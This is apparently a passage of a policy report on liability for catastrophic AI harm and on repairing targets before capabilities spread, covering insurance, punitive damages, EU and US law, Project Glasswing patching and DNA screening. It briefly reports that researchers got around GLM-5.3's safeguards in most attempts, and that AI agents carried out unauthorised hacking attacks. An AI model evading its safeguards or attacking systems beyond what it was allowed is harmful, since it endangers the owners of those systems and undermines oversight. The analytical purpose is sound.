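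Character Technologies, a smaller AI company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes that families had sued it, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs as a cause, along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will close the platform if it cannot find a suitable buyer. Anyone with an unpaid claim would normally have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors.

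### Compulsory insurance

A government could require the company to insure against the full $1 trillion. At a fair price the policy would cost $1 billion, or $500 million with the precaution. The company would then take the precaution, because spending $200 million on it would save $500 million on insurance.

This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, a fully insured company may take less care than one with its own $10 billion at stake. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that has to insure its nuclear plant and then spends too little on training operators, because the insurer cannot see how well they are trained. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had hired outside testers more easily than it could judge how seriously the staff took the testers' findings.

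Compulsory insurance can also exclude people whose work is worthwhile. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out parties with few assets. A university laboratory that wanted to publish a small, harmless model might not be able to afford a policy designed for a leading developer, unless the required cover depended on what the model could do.

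No insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss alone, and some are withdrawing from much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Insurers have little past data for setting prices, and a fault in one popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. The clauses still allow a company to buy separate AI cover, but a business that harms someone may not have any.

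### Gabriel Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In an article for Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll could be even higher. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that the company can afford.

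In the earlier example, the company expects to pay only $10 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, which leaves $990 million that it can ignore. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the same weakness in the model first causes a smaller accident. A court could then set:

punitive damages = ignored expected harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident = $990 million ÷ 0.2 = $4.95 billion

Leaving aside ordinary damages for the smaller accident, the company's expected liability is now the full $1 billion. If the precaution halves the chance of both accidents, it cuts that liability by $500 million and is worth buying. But if the smaller accident had only a 1 in 20 chance of happening, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, almost twice what the company owns. Punitive damages therefore also need to be backed by insurance. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk by Weil describes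 a framework that combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The company might also avoid the award by buying a cheaper fix, say for $50 million, that prevented the smaller accident but left the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate warning signs in this way, and proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Courts would have to decide this for each case and estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about such estimates, so similar cases could produce very different awards.

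American law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million in harm, a $4.95 billion award would be almost 50 times that. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and it calls for changing that law. It adds that most critics doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the plan is politically possible.

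Other critics, such as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, want liability to play a smaller part, mainly filling gaps until governments regulate advanced AI directly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. One clear strength of liability is that a developer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions would work.

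For open weights, an award after a smaller accident comes too late for the developer to repair the released copies, which is a serious weakness in the proposal. The proposal can still work if the developer considers a possible award before publishing. It offers little protection if the developer underestimates the risk, or if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

### The Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents

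The United States already has a system for accidents that one company could not pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the act encouraged private investment in nuclear power by limiting how much each plant owner could have to pay. The money comes in layers, for which Congressional Research Service (2025) gives these figures:

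| Source | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5 per cent surcharge on those payments | about $750 million |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

Owners pay into the second layer only if the damages from an accident exceed the site's own insurance. The Congressional Research Service describes this layer as the industry insuring itself. The layer gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because a serious accident at any one of them could cost the owner $158 million per reactor. Owners must also accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and waive most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018), so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless.

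The industry owes nothing beyond the cap. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but guarantees no particular sum, so taxpayers or victims would bear the rest, which could be large. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, or more than eleven times the American cap. The cap also weakens deterrence, just as limited assets do, because owners can ignore any harm above it.

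A similar fund for AI would pay victims of moderate accidents more reliably than a lawsuit against one company. But a fund of $16.3 billion would cover less than 2 per cent of $1 trillion in harm. If ten developers split the $1 trillion equally, each would owe $100 billion.

Nuclear plants also suit this arrangement better than published models do. Each reactor has a known location and a licensed owner, and the source of a large radiation release is usually clear. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, sells policies for individual sites. An AI fund could charge a developer for publishing a model, but it could not collect from unknown people who later alter the model. Victims might also be unable to show that any member's model was involved.

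### The EU's new rules on defective products

European law is about to make it easier to sue software companies. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so it will not cover the original releases of gpt-oss or Kimi K3. But a substantially modified version counts as a new product, so a company that sells one in 2027 could be liable.

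The directive counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". It is unclear whether the directive covers weights on their own, although it does cover components of other products.

The directive exempts free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A student who publishes a model as a hobby would probably be exempt, but a company that gives one away to attract customers may not be, because the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Some open-weight models would not fit that description, because their developers hold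 back code or forbid certain uses.

Suppose a start-up builds an open model into a medical adviser, and the adviser tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The patient can claim compensation from the start-up, and also from the model's developer if the developer published the model commercially and the model itself was defective. If the developer is exempt, the start-up alone is liable for the model's defects.

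A manufacturer's responsibility after sale depends on whether it still controls the product. Normally it can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, including a failure to supply an update needed for safety. This exception clearly affects hosted models. The publisher of an open-weight model is not responsible if a user fails to install a corrected version. The rule is reasonable for each company individually, but it means that a developer can reduce its later responsibilities by giving up the power to fix its model.

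Liability for altered models is harder to predict. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. But the directive treats a modification as within the maker's control if the maker "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence permits almost any modification, so victims could argue that the original developer remains responsible for all of them. Developers would reply that general permission is not control. Also, where no other safety rule sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee it. OpenAI foresaw that people would strip the safeguards from gpt-oss, and tested the result. A developer that did the same for a new model might make it harder to shift liability to whoever altered it.

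A third party's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. It is less clear that a model is defective merely because it can help a criminal, since courts will consider how much safety the public is entitled to expect and how people could reasonably be expected to use the product.

Victims get help proving their claims, but only if they can identify the model. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If the case is still too technically complex to prove in the usual way, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm when the victim shows that it is likely. The victim need not explain how the AI works internally.

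Unlike Price-Anderson, the directive forbids any cap on damages, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Financial losses count only if they result from one of those harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would also exclude many of the likely losses from a cyberattack, such as a bank's lost income or a hospital's corrupted records. Member states may set up a compensation fund for cases where the manufacturer is bankrupt, but they don't have to.

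The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap this left, including harm that AI agents cause during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough and that parts of it were not yet in force. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and its fines go to the authorities instead of the victims.

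### Alteration and crime in American courts

In the United States, state law decides most claims about defective products, and courts differ over whether a manufacturer is liable after someone alters its product. In a 1980 New York case, a plastic-moulding machine injured a teenager after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change. Courts in many other states hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they should have expected.

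Removing a model's refusals resembles cutting a hole in a safety gate, so New York's rule on modified products appears to favour publishers of open weights. But New York courts make an exception for products deliberately designed to work without the safety feature. A victim could argue that an open-weight model is such a product because its licence invites people to change it. In 1998 New York's highest court also held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Although a warning might protect a careless worker, it would not help the victims of someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose.

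Manufacturers also have a defence when someone uses their product to commit a deliberate crime. After the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, the building's owner sued companies that made fertiliser of the kind used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the bombers had turned the fertiliser into something quite different and the manufacturers could not have been expected to foresee the attack. Another appeals court had ruled similarly a year earlier in a case about the Oklahoma City bombing.

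AI developers may find it harder to use that defence because many publish detailed assessments of how criminals could misuse their models. An accurate assessment could therefore become evidence against the developer, which might discourage honest testing unless courts also treated a failure to test as careless.

No American court appears to have decided whether the publisher of an open-weight model is liable for harm done with an altered copy of it. The existing cases mostly concern services that companies still control. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims against Character Technologies over her son's death to proceed, and treated the company's app as a product for some of them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether the app was defective. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs,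 2026) reports that OpenAI has been sued over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

The attacks have increased support for stricter rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

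Porcaro argues that American courts do not need a new law, because they already impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. That doctrine would fit a company whose own agent breaks into someone's computers, but it fits published weights less well because courts usually apply it to whoever sets off the dynamite, not to the manufacturer. To hold the developer strictly liable, a court would have to treat publication itself as the dangerous activity.

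Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The effect would depend on the publisher's wealth. A wealthy company might stop releasing weights because it could lose billions over harm caused by a copy that a stranger altered. A start-up with almost no assets could publish an equally dangerous model and risk little more than bankruptcy.

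## Project Glasswing and the repair of targets before a capability spreads

Takedown notices, recall orders and damages all act on the people who publish or hold a model. Defenders can also repair the targets it could be used to attack. A repaired target is safe from that particular attack however many copies of the model exist, so nobody has to find the copies. The hard part, as in a car recall, is finding the targets and getting their owners to repair them.

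### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. An attacker could use it to take over a machine remotely without the user clicking on anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the program and published it on 14 April 2017. Nobody could recall it after that, just as Meta could not later recall LLaMA.

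Microsoft had already issued a patch on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and EternalBlue did not work on computers that had installed it. On 12 May, 59 days later, attackers whom the American and British governments have linked to North Korea released WannaCry. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Every NHS organisation it infected had Windows systems that were unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available.

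On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to get into patched ones on the same network, so one unpatched computer could let it spread through a whole company.

### The organisations that received Mythos first

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to get software patched before attacks came on a much larger scale. Anthropic expected other developers to match the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview soon. On 7 April 2026 it gave access to the model only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free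 use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

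OpenAI adopted a similar policy in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The partners can repair their own products. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and has to persuade the maintainers to repair it. Claude first lists suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, though some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings directly. The maintainers write and release a patch, which users then have to install.

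Anthropic keeps the details of each finding private while it waits for a patch, but publishes a hash of the finding in a public ledger. When it later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them.

The number reported in May, given below, comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

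| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the effort at the start goes into checking the suspected flaws. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966. They confirmed 94.2 per cent of these as real, but not all real flaws are serious. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4 per cent.

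The maintainers then become the bottleneck. Anthropic says several were so overloaded that they asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably excludes unpatched flaws. Companies fixing their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in about seven months of Glasswing.

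### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has published a much harsher assessment. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the count by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. Anthropic's ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, which gives a completion rate of 4.3 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply by publication.

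The dashboard's 629 is the better figure for patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, explains that it includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, while the ledger's 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed". The ledger is a poor guide to the pace of repair because it leaves out about two thirds of the patches on the dashboard. By its count, repairs have almost stopped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, on top of the 202 that Garrity (2026) had already counted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

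The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that match another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity misreads them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. Neither count includes the flaws the partners repaired in their own products, and Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the 217.

His main criticism still holds after these corrections, because even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers have left seven of every eight reported flaws unpatched. He is also right that Anthropic has shifted work onto volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were low severity. Maintainers lose time to false reports that they could have spent on real flaws.

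VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Garrity infers that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because most patches arrived in time, and it excludes the thousands of flaws that are still private.

A released patch also protects only the people who install it:

share of vulnerable installations repaired = share of flaws patched × share of users who install the patch

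If maintainers have patched 12.4 per cent of the reported flaws and 80 per cent of users install each patch, about 10 per cent of the flaws on users' systems are fixed, assuming every flaw is equally common. Browsers and phones update themselves, so a high share of their users can have the latest patches. Hospitals and factories often test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something else. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the rating agency Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

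### Shorter deadlines and the end of the head start

Software companies traditionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw within three months. Anthropic now sees flaws rediscovered more often as models improve, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time.

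A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but it can expose users if the maintainers miss it. Some had already missed the longer one. Anthropic says it had reported some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days earlier, had not yet disclosed them publicly, and gave those projects another 30 days. Publishing a patch can also put users at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI models make that comparison quicker, so users who delay an update run a greater risk than they did in 2017.

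By September, outsiders could download a model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Using simple techniques, they got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but an American government centre also assessed the model's hacking abilities and published its results on 17 September. Publication came a little over five months after Glasswing began, compared with an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models.

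Five months was long enough for Mozilla to repair Firefox, but not for volunteers to deal with thousands of reports. Defenders can still make progress after the head start ends, since they can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws too, but they no longer have a tool that most attackers lack.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some repairs involve replacing cryptographic methods used throughout the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and lets a computer check that a website or update is genuine. Its security depends on mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time.

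Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

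The repair is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics. Governments adopted these standards because a future quantum computer could break the older methods, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but have moved it up to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American government systems to speed up as well. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve and that organisations need systems that let them easily replace one algorithm with another.

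Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Publishing these attacks endangered nobody because they did not affect any system in use. The December discoveries concern cryptography that people already rely on, which is a good reason to publish less.

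Withholding the methods can only delay others, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and anyone with enough skill or a good enough model can find them. Two companies already have. The announcement may also help rivals by showing that there is something to find, as the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model did. But without it, few organisations would have hurried to replace their cryptography.

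Replacing it also cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data are at risk if:

years they must stay secret + years until the switch is finished > years until attackers can break the old method

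Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs three years to switch to a new encryption method, while attackers are ten years away from breaking the old one. The secrecy period and the switch add up to 23 years, which is more than ten, so the records are at risk. Switching today would protect everything the hospital sends from now on, but not the records somebody intercepted last year, which are as hard to recall as a model's released weights.

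### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a general case for using the head start, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". As the cost of matching a capability falls, permanently keeping it from everyone else would take ever more intrusive control over chips, software and research. Toner therefore recommends treating the first appearance of a dangerous capability as a warning and using the time before it spreads to prepare.

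A head start is long enough if:

time to notice the capability + time to develop a defence + time to install it < head start

Developers can shorten the first of these by testing their models early and telling defenders what they find. They can lengthen the head start by keeping weights private and secure, although a theft could end it without defenders noticing.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, sorts preparations by when they interrupt the harm. Some avoid the harmful use of a model, others defend against it when it happens, and others remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the police could deter the attackers, the hospital could patch its computers, and it could keep backups and paper procedures so that doctors can go on working. Backups and paper procedures are useful even if nobody knows which flaw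 the attackers will exploit. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on the models themselves become harder to maintain as more developers can build models with the same capabilities, so society needs other protection in addition to those controls.

### DNA orders and vaccines

A software company can write one patch and send it to a billion devices, but defences against a biological attack usually take much longer to develop and install.

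One of the faster repairs is screening at companies that make DNA to order. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally need to buy pieces of DNA. The company can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, but did not announce until 2024 that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen. A year later, an executive order called for those rules to be replaced within 90 days, and officials missed the deadline.

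Screening also has gaps. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the order. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which takes outside companies out of the process and leaves any screening to the machine.

The screening programs can be patched quickly because they are software. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Some screening programs missed many of them. The researchers warned the developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. As with Glasswing, defenders got the information first, but the repair helps only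 at companies that screen and have installed the update.

Medical defences are slower. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was the fastest vaccine development in history, yet it took longer than the Glasswing head start. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut development to 100 days, but making and delivering billions of doses would take more time.

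Governments therefore need to start preparing before a model shows a dangerous biological capability. As a precaution, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models matched that capability within a year, governments had until the summer of 2026 to prepare. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks help against many airborne diseases, so governments can invest in them without knowing which pathogen an attacker might choose.

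### Defenders without staff or access

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Organisations differ greatly in how well they can use such a warning. A large bank has a security team that can install a patch the same day, while a small water company may have nobody assigned to do it.

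Choosing who gets a model first adds to this inequality. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and several, including Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic. They could repair their products months before smaller competitors had comparable tools. Foreign defenders also depended on American decisions, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access after the export-control order in June.

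Hospitals and water plants run on software from Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux community, so repairing that software protects many organisations that could never have used Mythos themselves. Giving everyone access to Mythos at once would also have given it to attackers. These are good reasons to give the makers of widely used software early access, but they do not explain why a bank such as JPMorganChase should get it before other banks.

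Anthropic has since widened access. In October it replaced Glasswing's single group with three tiers, and security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for open-source projects. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on another programme, with 11 security firms, for people who defend industrial equipment. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a free scan is of limited use to a volunteer who has no time to read the results.

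Some targets cannot be patched. The maker of an old medical scanner may have gone out of business, and a factory may be unable to stop a controller that must run day and night. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in technical standards that many products share, may take longer to fix than its new deadlines allow. Owners of equipment they cannot patch can disconnect it from the internet or restrict which computers may contact it. Replacing it is safer but expensive, and a water company may have expected its controllers to last 20 years.
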